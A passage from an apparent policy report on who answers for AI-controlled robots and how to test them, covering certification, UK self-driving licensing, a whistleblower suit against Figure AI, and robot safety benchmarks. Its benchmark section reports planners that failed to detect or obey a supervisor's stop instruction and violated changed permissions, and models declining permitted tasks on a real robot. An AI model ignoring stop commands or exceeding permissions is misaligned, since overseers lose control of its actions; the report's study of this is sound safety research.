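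The table may also leave out some companies. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026), a follow-up post, extends accountability to the environments that AI models learn to simulate. Suppose the canteen developer tests its robot in a simulated room from another supplier, and the simulated mugs never spill. The robot could pass every test and then scald someone because of a fault in the simulation, which appears in none of the four columns.

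### Keeping one party answerable for the whole

Supporters of divided duties reply that one party should stay answerable for the complete robot, whatever the others have promised. Stanford Law School wants companies to distribute responsibility deliberately while keeping "a clear point of responsibility" for the system in use. It does not accept a complicated supply chain as an excuse for failing to judge the product's risks.

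The sources differ on who this party should be. Stanford Law School and IMDA choose the organisation that deploys the system, which in the canteen would be the catering firm. The car industry's method relies on the integrator. For a bank that builds and runs its own software agents, these are the same organisation. But a catering firm cannot judge whether 3,000 knife trials were enough or whether the camera is in the right place. The developer is the better choice for the robot's design and updates, as under the Machinery Regulation, while the catering firm should answer for how it uses the robot.

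Being answerable could mean that the developer must confirm, before the robot starts work and after each update, that somebody has tested every part and every connection between them. This would be more useful than requiring the developer only to pay for injuries, which would compensate the diner but oblige nobody to find the gap beforehand. If the developer had to do all the work itself, this position would be little different from placing every duty on the developer.

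The developer would then need a legal right to see its suppliers' evidence, and an authority would need the power to enforce it. If Google refused to provide test results for a new planner, the developer could keep the robot switched off, but it would lose its customers while Google lost almost nothing. A penalty for withholding the results would give Google a stronger reason to share them.

Companies can have separate duties before an accident and still each be liable for the full compensation afterwards. Liu opposes undifferentiated joint liability, but under the EU's Product Liability Directive an injured diner can already claim the full amount from any company that is liable. That rule is worth keeping because without it she might have to prove what share of her injury came from the planner, the camera and the brakes, and then collect from each company separately. The companies are better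 placed to settle those shares among themselves, using the record.

The arrangement still depends on the answerable company staying in business. A developer with ten employees could close while its robots were still clearing tables. The provider would keep updating the planner and the robot maker could still supply brakes, but nobody would check that a new planner worked safely with the old arms. A law could require the developer to arrange a successor in advance, or reserve the role for a single licensed party with enough money and staff to continue it.

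## The case for an outside assessor or a single licensed party

Under the three arrangements described so far, a company in the supply chain decides whether its own work is safe enough. The canteen developer may run 3,000 knife trials, but it also judges the results, and a bad result would delay its first sale. Supporters of a fourth position want somebody outside the chain to make that decision. One version would require an independent body to test and certify a robot before it works among the public. The other follows the law on self-driving vehicles and would make one licensed company answer to a regulator for the whole system.

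### A dispute over safety tests at Figure AI

Figure AI, a Californian company, builds humanoid robots and trains Helix, the VLA that controls them, so it is the model provider, robot maker and application developer. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

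Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes Gruendel's complaint in detail. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a gash about 6 millimetres deep into a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. He says the company had no system for reporting incidents when he joined in 2024. He says it later dropped the certification of an emergency stop, and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

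Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two investors, and that he claims Figure "gutted" the plan in the month that a large funding round closed. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, five weeks after a favourable review. He calls this retaliation for his warnings. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court.

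Gruendel's claims rest on California protections for employees who report dangers or unlawful conduct, according to a law firm's note, DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). One of these laws presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of a complaint is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. A jury could therefore find for Gruendel without deciding whether the robots were safe. Figure had not responded in court when the first reports appeared, and no judge or jury seems to have ruled on the allegations since.

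If Gruendel is right, the tests found a serious hazard, but executives who needed a product to sell decided what to do about it. Outsiders cannot easily confirm Figure's account, even if it is right, because the company holds the test data and the safety plan. Public statements by staff don't help much either, since Gruendel himself praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn in June 2025.

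One contested case suggests that an outside assessor would need the right to see unfavourable results and the power to make decisions that the company's executives cannot reverse. It cannot show how often companies overrule their safety engineers.

### A certificate before the robot goes to work

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews policy in the United States, the EU and the UK, and recommends that national bodies require AI-controlled robots to pass safety evaluations and be certified for public use. Each system would come with a document describing its training data, its safety benchmark results, where it is meant to work and the manufacturer's safety measures. Auditors would check manufacturers and developers.

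Governments could then forbid anyone to run the robot outside the uses in that document. The canteen robot's certificate might cover clearing plates and lidded cups in staff canteens, with the laser scanner switched on. The catering firm would then break the law if it lent the robot to a nursery at weekends, even if nobody had changed the software. To help with enforcement, robots might have to broadcast their identity, as drones in the United States do.

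The tests could examine whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a real room, whether the robot keeps to its stated uses, and whether somebody can trick or hack it into doing harm. Perlo and colleagues would set different requirements for different risks, so a child's toy would not face the same tests as a driverless car. They also mention a stricter option, which would require quantitative proof that a robot is safe before it goes into use. That would probably rule out any robot that relies on a VLA to handle steak knives near diners.

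The paper leaves the pass mark for technical experts to work out and does not choose an assessor. A government could set up a national laboratory, perhaps inside an existing AI safety institute, or give the work to private companies.

### What certifiers can examine in 2026

Private testing firms such as UL Solutions and TÜV SÜD already certify robots against published standards, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for service robots. These firms can examine the canteen robot's battery and wiring, measure how quickly the arms stop, and check that the scanner and emergency stop fail as rarely as their makers claim. They can also review how the developer assessed the risks and wrote the software for the safety functions.

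Outside assessors cannot certify that the planner will recognise a knife under a napkin, because no robot standard provides an agreed set of test scenes or an acceptable failure rate for open-ended work. ISO's 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI discusses methods but sets no requirements for a product to meet. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lets an assessor check whether a company's safety case is complete and well supported, but it doesn't prescribe how well the product must perform.

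Perlo and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate these robots. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside fences within 18 months, with standards nowhere near ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who says humanoids are about ten years behind self-driving vehicles in the systems companies need to learn from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it would benefit if robot companies agreed.

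A certificate that covers only the scanner is still worth having. But a buyer who sees a certification mark on the robot may assume it covers the whole machine, including the robot's judgement about knives. If certification became compulsory before anyone could test that judgement, the certificate would have to state plainly that the judgement was untested, or restrict the robot to work that did not depend on it.

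### One company that answers for the vehicle

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses licensing. Before a company can run delivery vans in Leeds with nobody on board, the Secretary of State, a government minister, must decide that the vans pass a "self-driving test". They must be able to travel acceptably safely, and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, while no person controls them or watches them ready to intervene. The authorisation specifies the places and circumstances in which they may do so, so permission for Leeds by day need not cover a motorway at night.

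The minister must judge safety with particular regard to a published statement of principles. The principles must be designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Regulations can set out how a company applies and how officials examine its vehicles. The company has to convince the government that its vehicles are safe, whereas most manufacturers under the EU's Machinery Regulation only have to assess their own product.

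Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. A journey with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Weightmans' *Driverless trucks and vans* warns fleet owners not to confuse the two. If a van stops on a tram track because its software mistook the rails for a kerb, the operator has to deal with the stopped van, and the self-driving entity has to make sure that the fault is fixed.

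One company can hold both roles, and Taylor Wessing expects that the operator will typically be the manufacturer. Any company that holds either role must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to carry it out. A public register names the self-driving entity for every authorisation, so an injured cyclist would not have to work out which of several suppliers to approach first.

The operator does most of the monitoring. Applicants for a licence will need to show how they will oversee vehicles, manage incidents, maintain cybersecurity and share data, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*. The government also has a general duty to monitor authorised vehicles, and its inspectors can investigate incidents.

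It can be a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, and the offence is aggravated if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Under a similar law for robots, a company that hid alarming impact test results from the regulator could face prosecution, and its safety engineer would have more than employment law to rely on.

The minister can suspend an authorisation without the company's agreement if a vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, no longer passes the test or has failed to meet a requirement. The minister can also suspend it while investigating a suspicion that one of these things has happened. The suspension can take effect as soon as the minister issues the notice. Police can stop, seize and detain individual vehicles, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains.

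The power to act on suspicion would be useful after an accident like the steak-knife injury, for which each party blames another. A regulator could suspend the use of all robots of that type on the day of the injury and determine the cause later. However, a suspension only removes legal permission, so somebody still has to stop each machine safely.

Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect. In 2024, Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* listed that statement, the authorisation rules and operator licensing among the parts still to come, and gave 2026 as the target for the first self-driving vehicles on the roads. An official copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the chapter on operators as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act*,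 a summary updated in September 2026, says full implementation is still expected. The Act therefore offers a detailed design for a licensing scheme, but no evidence yet that the scheme prevents accidents.

### The UN's emphasis on the manufacturer's procedures

United Nations rules on automated driving, which many countries use when they approve new types of vehicle, put more weight on how the manufacturer works. An early one, Regulation No. 157, covers cars that keep their own lane and speed on motorways. The newer rules cover automated driving in general and are based on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that the system is safe for its stated use. The approval authority, or a technical body acting for it, examines that argument and tests the vehicle.

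It also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures by which the company finds hazards, approves changes and learns from incidents. An auditor at the canteen developer's office might ask who can block a software release, and whether that person has ever done so. The auditor might also pick three near misses from the log and trace what the company did about each. An audit like this could have established, without a lawsuit, whether Figure had an incident-reporting system.

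The British operator's licence authorises a company to oversee vehicles on the road, and the UN rules have no equivalent. A government could combine the two approaches, using the safety case and the audit to decide whether a robot may go into use, and a licence to determine who answers for it afterwards.

### What a small developer could afford

An outside assessment would probably cost about the same however many robots a company sells, so it would burden small developers most. Lower requirements for lower risks would help developers of towel-folding robots more than they would help the canteen developer. That developer could save money if its suppliers had already paid for assessments of the planner and the arms. But Perlo and colleagues want certification to cover whether the hardware and software work together, and no supplier can have every combination assessed in advance.

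A licence might be a greater obstacle than a certificate, because an honest, competent firm with ten employees could still fail a test of financial standing. It would then need a larger company, perhaps the robot maker, to hold the licence for it, and that company would want a say in the design and a share of the income. Diners would gain a responsible party that was less likely to disappear, but the market would probably lose some small developers.

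Certification could also help a careful small company show caterers why its more limited robot is worth buying. Perlo and colleagues accept that buyers may sometimes reward safety even without regulation, as Apple has made privacy a selling point. But they expect the profits available from robots to lead companies to release products quickly and resist oversight.

### Certificates that expire with each update

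An assessor examines a particular version of a robot. If the canteen robot's certificate names its planner, and Google retires that planner with a month's notice, the developer must either get a new certificate within the month or stop selling and running the robot. If the certificate stayed in force after an update, it would describe the old version, but reassessing everything after each update would be slow and might discourage companies from releasing updates that make robots safer.

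One solution is to certify only the parts that do not depend on the model. The scanner, the speed limits and the emergency stop stay the same when the planner changes, so their certificate can stay valid. But this leaves out the planner's decisions about knives, where an outside opinion would be most useful.

Another option is to approve the procedure for making changes. The developer would agree in advance which trials to repeat after an update and which results would make it reject the new version, and the assessor would periodically check that it had kept to the agreement. Small changes could go ahead without a new assessment, but a planner that failed the knife trials would need one. The UN's audits and the British duty to keep passing the test both resemble this approach. The developer would again judge its own results between visits, but against criteria it could not quietly relax.

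Perlo and colleagues report that Chinese officials have introduced rules on remote software updates to self-driving vehicles, because such updates can create bugs or hide defects. A robot certifier would need a similar rule that also covers updates a hosted model's provider makes without asking the developer.

### Finding enough assessors

Assessing a robot that runs on a general model takes knowledge of machine safety, machine learning and the work the robot will do. People who know the first two fields are in demand at the companies they would have to assess. Perlo and colleagues found few reliable benchmarks for such robots, so the first assessors would have to invent some of their tests.

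When officials lack the capacity to check, they may rely on the word of the people they regulate, as has happened with drones. The EU requires a responsible pilot for every flight, but national aviation authorities often accept pilots' own declarations that their flights pose little danger to people nearby. That may be reasonable for a light drone over an empty field. If robot certification went the same way, the developer would vouch for its own robot and the outside assessor would do little checking.

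If developers choose and pay their assessors, a lenient assessor may attract more business than a strict one. A national laboratory would avoid this, but small developers could wait months for an appointment. Governments could reduce the incentive to be lenient by assigning assessors themselves and publishing the reasons for refusals. They could also send the few competent assessors to the riskiest uses first.

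### How far the comparison with cars goes

Perlo and colleagues think cars are the easier case, because cars usually stay on roads and governments have regulated them for decades. A self-driving van has one job, so its assessor can compare it with a careful and competent human driver and use traffic law to judge whether it has made a mistake. A general-purpose robot may both clear tables and fold tablecloths, and neither task has an equivalent of traffic law or an official test of human competence.

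The British scheme would suit a robot with fixed work better than this suggests. Its test applies to stated locations and circumstances, so a regulator could authorise the canteen robot to clear plates in staff canteens and consider mugs later. The regulator could compare the robot's record of spills and cuts with an employee's over the same number of lunches. The developer would be the licensed entity. It might also hold the operator's licence if its staff supervised the robots remotely, since a catering firm is unlikely to want one.

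A household robot is harder to fit into this scheme. A family might ask it to unload the dishwasher, feed the dog and help a grandfather out of a chair. If the regulator authorised each task separately, it could take years to approve enough of them for the robot to be useful. A general permission for "housework" would avoid that delay, but the assessor could test only a tiny part of what it covered. Regulators could authorise a few well-tested tasks at first and forbid the rest, but the robot would then have to recognise when a request fell outside its permission, and the assessor would have to test that ability as well.

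## Whether tests of the model predict how the finished robot behaves

People who hold the four positions disagree about who should test partly because they disagree about how well a test of the model predicts the finished robot's behavior. If a provider's results reliably predicted how often finished robots hurt people, the provider could do most of the testing once for all its customers, and an outside assessor could certify a planner before anyone connected it to a robot arm. If the results predict little, every developer has to test its own robot, and a catering firm can learn almost nothing from a planner's high score about how its robot will behave during lunch service.

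### Tests of judgement

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark tests whether a model understands physical danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) ran it on the leading models of September 2025.

In the first part, the model reads 319 short scenes based on injury records from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury from four options and rates its severity. It then reads a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, and judges how the action would change the risk and how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards. Five people answered the same questions about each scene, and the team dropped the scenes on which these five disagreed too much.

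GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. Judging actions was harder, with top scores of 74% for an action's effect and 66% for the severity of the injury that might follow. A robot has to choose actions, so these lower figures matter more in the canteen. Smaller and faster models, the kind that fit on a robot's own computer, generally did worse.

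The second part uses 287 computer-generated video clips in which a safe scene turns dangerous. The model has to recognise the risk and identify the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were less accurate at recognising risks on video than in writing, by 27% and 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last safe moment was off by 0.75 seconds on average.

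The third part consists of 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body or task. For example, one rule is that the robot can lift at most 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both. The user then asks the model to point to the objects the robot can handle, and pointing to even one forbidden object counts as breaking the rule. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and rules about the shape and type of the gripper were among the hardest to follow.

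Those rates would not carry over directly to ordinary work. Every image contained at least one forbidden object, which made the images harder to judge than most canteen tables. But Jindal and colleagues made the test easier by removing images when the human raters could not agree whether anything in them broke the rule. A real lunch includes plenty of unclear cases, such as a mug that might be hot.

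The models in the study are also more than a year old. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2, Google's current planner, beats its predecessor and competing models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

Google's newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to the canteen planner's job. According to Parada, it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. If the canteen robot found a mug filled to the brim, a good response might be to call a member of staff. ER 2's model card refers readers to a separate safety report for the results. Neither the card nor the launch announcements show how often the planner made the right choice.

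### From a correct answer to a safe movement

A model can correctly identify a knife as dangerous when asked and still have the robot offer it to someone blade first. The questions in ASIMOV-2.0 point to the danger, and the model has nothing else to do while answering them. In the canteen, nobody asks the planner which injury is most likely, so it has to identify the danger from the knife unprompted while keeping track of a stack of plates.

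Two older benchmarks suggest that models often fail to act on the hazards they recognise. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes AGENTSAFE, which gives robot planners 1,350 hazardous tasks and tests perception, planning and execution separately. Even models with good perception refused almost none of the tasks. In SafeAgentBench, which has 750 household tasks, models refused only 5–10% of the dangerous instructions. The review adds that such tests mostly take place in household simulators, so they don't establish how a robot would behave in a real home.

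The movement can also go wrong after a correct decision. In the third part of ASIMOV-2.0, the model answers by marking a point on a picture, but the VLA would then have to move a gripper there without, for example, knocking over a mug next to it. Google tested ER 2 with a person steering the robot remotely, which can help separate planning mistakes from movement mistakes. When the operator is skilled, most of the remaining mistakes probably come from the planner. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 whether a human operator, a real VLA or a simulated one carried out the instructions, which is some evidence that improvements in the planner carry over from one to another.

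Other faults appear only when the planner and a physical robot work together over many steps. *AgenticLab* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared platform for such trials because research groups' different set-ups had made their results hard to compare. Trials on the physical robot exposed failures that simulations and tests that use questions about images often miss.

### Tests with a person in the scene

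*LEASH* (2026) compares how leading general AI models behave around people in simulation and on a physical robot. The physical tasks included moving a cleaver around a person's hand and passing someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely, and in many trials the robot didn't begin the movement. But in simulation, the two GPT models rarely declined tasks that involved people.

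The models were more cautious on the real robot than in simulation, which is better for a diner than the reverse. But anyone who relied on the simulation would have expected a robot that passes knives and got one that mostly refuses or does nothing. Two tasks also give little evidence of what the same models would do with a tray of mugs.

*Tripwire* (2026) measures more clearly how much depends on the software around a model. It examines robot arms when a person disturbs their work, for example by putting a hand near the gripper. The movement model was the same in each comparison. When it ran alone, the arm touched the person in 86 of 168 scenes. With an ordinary supervising agent, a second model that directs the first, the arm did so in 66. When the supervising agent could also write small programs to interrupt the arm, the number fell to 32.

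The same model had a contact rate of 51%, 39% or 19%, depending on software that a developer could choose. A provider that tested the model alone would have published 51%, which would have been too pessimistic for a developer with good interrupts.

In a second experiment in *Tripwire*, however, the choice of model also mattered. The researchers kept the interrupt software and replaced the supervising model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with another. The robot then touched the person in 17 of 40 scenes instead of 9, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. It completed the task in 13 scenes instead of 15, which could easily be chance, so a comparison of success rates would not have revealed the model's effect.

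The interrupts kept the robot from finishing some tasks. With a person present, 71 of the 168 attempts ended with neither a contact nor a finished task, compared with 45 when nobody was there. A canteen robot that left 42% of its tasks unfinished would not be much use, even if it was gentle. Contact also does not always cause injury, since a brush from a slow, padded gripper may do no harm.

### The same model on another robot

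Google DeepMind's on-robot VLA had no training on the Dexmate or SO101 robots before the last stage. It succeeded in 75.6% of attempts on the Dexmate and 53.3% on the SO101, but those rates were 24.4% and 6.7% with the smallest amount of training data. The previous version of the model reached only 33.3% and 6.7% with the most data.

The newer version did better on both robots, so a test on one would have predicted which version would do better on the other. It would not have predicted the success rate, which was much lower on the SO101 than on the Dexmate, although the tasks on the two robots may not have been equally hard.

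The figures are also less exact than their decimal places make them look. Every percentage in the comparison equals a whole number of successes out of 45, so each may come from only 45 attempts, though Google DeepMind does not give the number of attempts in the card. If the model succeeded in 24 of 45 attempts on the SO101, its true success rate on that robot could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 67%.

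Changes in the surroundings can matter as much as changes to the robot's body. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks in seven ways, including the lighting, the camera angle and the arm's starting position. Models that had succeeded in 95% of the original tasks fell below 30% after modest changes. Rewording the instruction had little effect, apparently because the models largely ignored it. A model that does well on the reworded tasks may therefore still fail to follow instructions. A canteen developer might instruct a VLA to leave the knives alone and find that it clears them as usual.

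Real-world comparisons have been better at ranking models than at predicting failure rates. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators at seven universities to choose their own tasks and rooms. In each comparison, an evaluator ran two models on the same type of robot arm without knowing which was which, then said which had done better. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven models. The variety of rooms makes the ranking more believable than one from a single laboratory, but it doesn't show how often the best model fails, for example by dropping a mug, which a developer needs to know.

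Google's robotics team found something similar using simulation. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), it used a video generator to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each movement, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator was good at predicting which versions of the VLA would do better than others, so a provider could use it to reject a poor version before testing it on a real robot. But a video generator can make an arm look right while getting the weight of a full mug wrong, so its errors may be largest in the situations that lead to spills and injuries.

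### Fine-tuning, prompts and filters

Most of these tests used a model as the provider supplied it or as the researchers adapted it, but the developer's product contains a changed version. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety training, which is one reason to doubt that test results from before the change still apply.

Fine-tuning on very little data can also make a model safer. Jindal and colleagues trained an earlier Google planner on 200 pairs of rules and images, with worked examples of how to check each object against the rule. They then trained it further, penalising it for pointing to a forbidden object. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model they had tested, while its pointing accuracy hardly changed. The canteen developer also records 200 demonstrations. A set that small is enough to change how a model behaves, so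 the developer has to test for safety after fine-tuning, even if the provider did so before.

Developers also write prompts, which are standing instructions to the model, and add filters that block some inputs or outputs. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that these parts can reinforce, weaken or cancel each other, and that testing each part alone misses the combined effect. They compare an AI supply chain to a blended soup, in which a taster may notice that something is off but cannot tell which ingredient is causing it.

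In the canteen, the provider might train the planner to ask for help when it is unsure, and the developer might then add an instruction not to bother the diners. Both choices are reasonable, but together they could lead the planner to guess, and neither company would discover this by testing only its own part.

Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual and concerns language models, so it does not show how large such effects are in robots. *Tripwire* reports one measurement in a narrow setting. The added software made the robot safer there, so combining components can also improve safety.

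### What happens after an update

An update can change a robot's permissions as well as its skills, and the software around the model has to detect the change. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a household simulator. In 25 of its 125 scenarios, one of the robot's abilities changed during a task. The ability might get a new version number, lose a permission or go out of service. A good planner would check its plan against the new rules before continuing.

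The study compared four planners. The one with dedicated checks for versions and permissions detected every upgrade and never violated the new permissions. The other three detected between 40% and 68% of the upgrades and violated the new permissions at rates of 28% to 50%, yet they completed every task in that part of the benchmark. The planner with the checks completed 80%.

The results were similar when a supervisor intervened during a task, for example to tell the robot to stop. The planner with the checks always detected the intervention and complied. Another planner detected it 56% of the time and complied 40% of the time, and the remaining two never detected it.

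These numbers are weak evidence about real products. The planners were simplified models of common designs, the tests used no physical robot, and the researchers wrote the rules that determined the correct answers. They also built the careful planner with checks for the things the benchmark measures. Unsurprisingly, a planner without a version check misses version changes. The useful finding is that ordinary success rates can fail to reveal that the check is missing.

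An upgrade in *EmbodiedGovBench* also differs from the update that worries the canteen developer most. A retrained planner may have the same permissions as before but confuse knives with spoons more often. To detect this, the developer has to test the new planner on knives.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

A mistake that happens once in 100 movements, as in Rachman and colleagues' example, soon shows up in trials. Developers also want to know about mistakes that happen once in 10,000 tasks, particularly if they involve a blade.

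The rule behind the 3,000 knife trials comes from the probability of completing every trial without a failure. If a robot fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, that probability is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* trials. The developer solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the failure rate at which a run without failures would happen only 5% of the time. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would have made such a run even less likely.

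The developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. One robot that does 200 tasks a day would take 150 days. If it fails once, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 4.74/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the developer needs about 47,400 trials, or 237 days.

Even a robot twice as good as the target will usually fail such a test. With a true failure rate of one in 20,000, it would fail an average of 1.5 times in 30,000 trials and have only a 22% chance of completing them without a failure. A company that kept restarting the trials until it got a run without failures could eventually pass without improving the robot. An assessor should ask for the results of every run, including those the company abandoned.

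The developer also has to decide what counts as a trial. If every movement counts, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day could collect 30,000 trials in three days. But the share of movements that go well doesn't show how often a diner gets burnt. The movements involved in lifting one mug are also hardly independent, because if the gripper takes hold badly, everything that follows is likely to go badly too.

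Whole tasks can be related as well. All 200 on a given day may share the same lighting, menu and smear on the camera lens. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 200 tasks a day and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 3. The 30,000 trials would then be equivalent to roughly 10,000 independent ones, and matching 30,000 independent trials would take about 450 days instead of 150. The correction is approximate for very rare failures, but it shows why 30 days in each of five canteens can be more informative than 150 days in one.

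A long run of ordinary work may also contain very few of the situations that matter. If a knife lies hidden under a napkin in one task out of 500, then 30,000 tasks include only about 60 hidden knives. Even if the robot handles all 60 safely, its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as about 5%. The developer would learn more from several thousand tests with a knife deliberately hidden under a napkin and a dummy hand on the table.

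Staged trials can include only the hazards the developer thinks of, such as a hidden knife, and staff who set up the same scene all afternoon tend to make it tidier than a real table. These trials give good evidence about known hazards, but ordinary operation is more likely to reveal unknown ones.

Trials cannot realistically show that a learned model meets the standard of a safety-rated device. Performance level d requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate that, one robot would have to run for about three million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate a safety controller's rating from the known failure rates of its components, the duplication between them and the built-in fault checks. Nobody has comparable data for the numbers inside a neural network. Jindal and colleagues hope that better scores will help AI systems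 to meet such standards, but a model that breaks physical rules in more than a third of test images is far from meeting them.

### When a change restarts the count

Trial results come from the robot as it was when tested. If part of it later changes, the developer has to work out which results depended on that part.

| What changes | Results to collect again | Results that probably still hold |
|---|---|---|
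| The planner | Recognising knives and spills, refusing requests, asking for help; complete tasks on the robot | Braking distance, scanner zones, behaviour in a power failure |
| The VLA or its fine-tuning | Grasping, carrying, collisions; complete tasks | The planner's answers about recorded scenes; braking at the same speed and load |
| The make of hand | Grip, dropped items, contact force; complete tasks | The planner's recognition of objects, unless the new hand blocks the camera |
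| The room, lighting or camera position | Recognition, reach, distance from people; complete tasks | Motor and gripper tests |

Trials of complete tasks appear in every row because they depend on every part of the system. The 30,000 trials are therefore the most expensive evidence to obtain and the easiest to invalidate. If the provider replaces the planner twice a year, a single robot with a 150-day trial would spend about 300 days a year under test.

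The developer can avoid some of the work by keeping the camera images from earlier trials and running them through the new planner. It could check 3,000 knife scenes overnight without moving a robot arm. If the new planner recognised a knife in every image where the old one did, the developer would have fair evidence that its visual recognition had not got worse. But a replay stops being accurate as soon as the new planner makes a different choice, because the recorded video still shows what happened after the old planner's choice.

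The developer would need to compare the old and new versions on dangerous scenes before counting the old trials as partial evidence about the new version. The two versions are sometimes similar, but similar performance at the task is a poor reason to assume similar safety. In *Tripwire*, replacing the supervising model nearly doubled the number of contacts, while success hardly changed. A provider can make the comparison possible by keeping the old version available.

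Small changes may not require a developer to restart testing from the beginning. A new tablecloth is strictly a change of room, but a developer whose earlier trials covered ten different tablecloths has good grounds to continue. Varied trials are therefore more useful than trials in a single spotless test kitchen, whose results apply to little beyond that kitchen.

### When robots can pool their results

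A group of robots can collect trials much faster than one. A hundred canteen robots each doing 200 tasks a day would complete 30,000 in a day and a half, which would make it practical to check for one-in-10,000 failures between planner updates.

The sum is meaningful only if the robots are alike in the ways that affect the failure, with the same versions of the planner and the VLA, the same hands and similar camera positions. Their owners also have to report every failure by the same definition. If one canteen counts a scratched table and another counts only injuries, the total has no clear meaning. Whether anyone detects the failures depends on how well they watch the robots.

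An average can also hide one dangerous site. Suppose 99 of the 100 canteens have no failures, but the other uses bone-handled knives that the planner mistakes for bread sticks once in every 100 tasks. The average is one failure in 10,000 tasks, but people in that canteen face two failures a day. Pooled results should therefore come with a breakdown by site, robot and type of cutlery.

A provider can pool some results more widely than a developer can. If robots with different arms send pictures of cutlery to the same planner, the provider can combine the pictures to estimate how often the planner confuses knives and spoons. It cannot combine spills in the same way, because they depend on the arms. Results are best pooled by the part that may be at fault, which is one reason to record which part made each decision.

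Pooling also exposes people to the robot before the evidence is complete. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the first 30,000 tasks would include about 30 failures in canteens with real diners. A developer should run staged trials first, beginning with plates and empty cups. It could add mugs and knives once the results justified the risk.

### What each party's tests can establish

A provider's tests are most useful for ruling out unsuitable models. A planner that cannot recognise a steak knife in a clear photograph is unfit for any canteen, whichever robot arms it controls. The provider cannot give a failure rate for a robot it has never tested, but it can show whether a new version does worse than the old one on the same scenes. The results on different robots suggest that such rankings often carry over.

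A robot maker's measurements of braking, grip and contact force carry over to the finished robot more reliably, because they mostly do not depend on which model gives the commands. The developer's trials are the first to show how the parts behave together, and they can measure common failures and failures in staged scenes. Rare failures in ordinary use may show up only in reports from many operators. An outside assessor can repeat a sample of the developer's trials and choose scenes the developer did not expect, but would also need a very large number of trials to measure rare failures.

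The remaining dispute is over how much a good result for the model should reduce the testing of each robot. Researchers could settle much of this by scoring, say, eight planners on a test such as ASIMOV-Agentic and publishing a prediction of how often each would cause unsafe contact. They would then install all eight in several kinds of finished robot and run the same staged scenes in different rooms, with dummy hands in place of people.

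The researchers would need about 23,500 independent trials of each planner to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that causes unsafe contact once in 1,000 tasks from one that does so twice. Ten robots each doing 200 tasks a day would take 12 days per planner, or just over three months for all eight. A large provider or a national laboratory could afford this, but the canteen developer could not.

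A law could accept the provider's results in place of some of the developer's trials if the scores predicted the contacts on robots and in rooms that the researchers had not used to make the prediction. If the safest planner on one robot were among the worst on another, the law would have to keep requiring a test of each combination of planner and robot, and small developers would need help paying for those tests.

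## Who can watch robots in use

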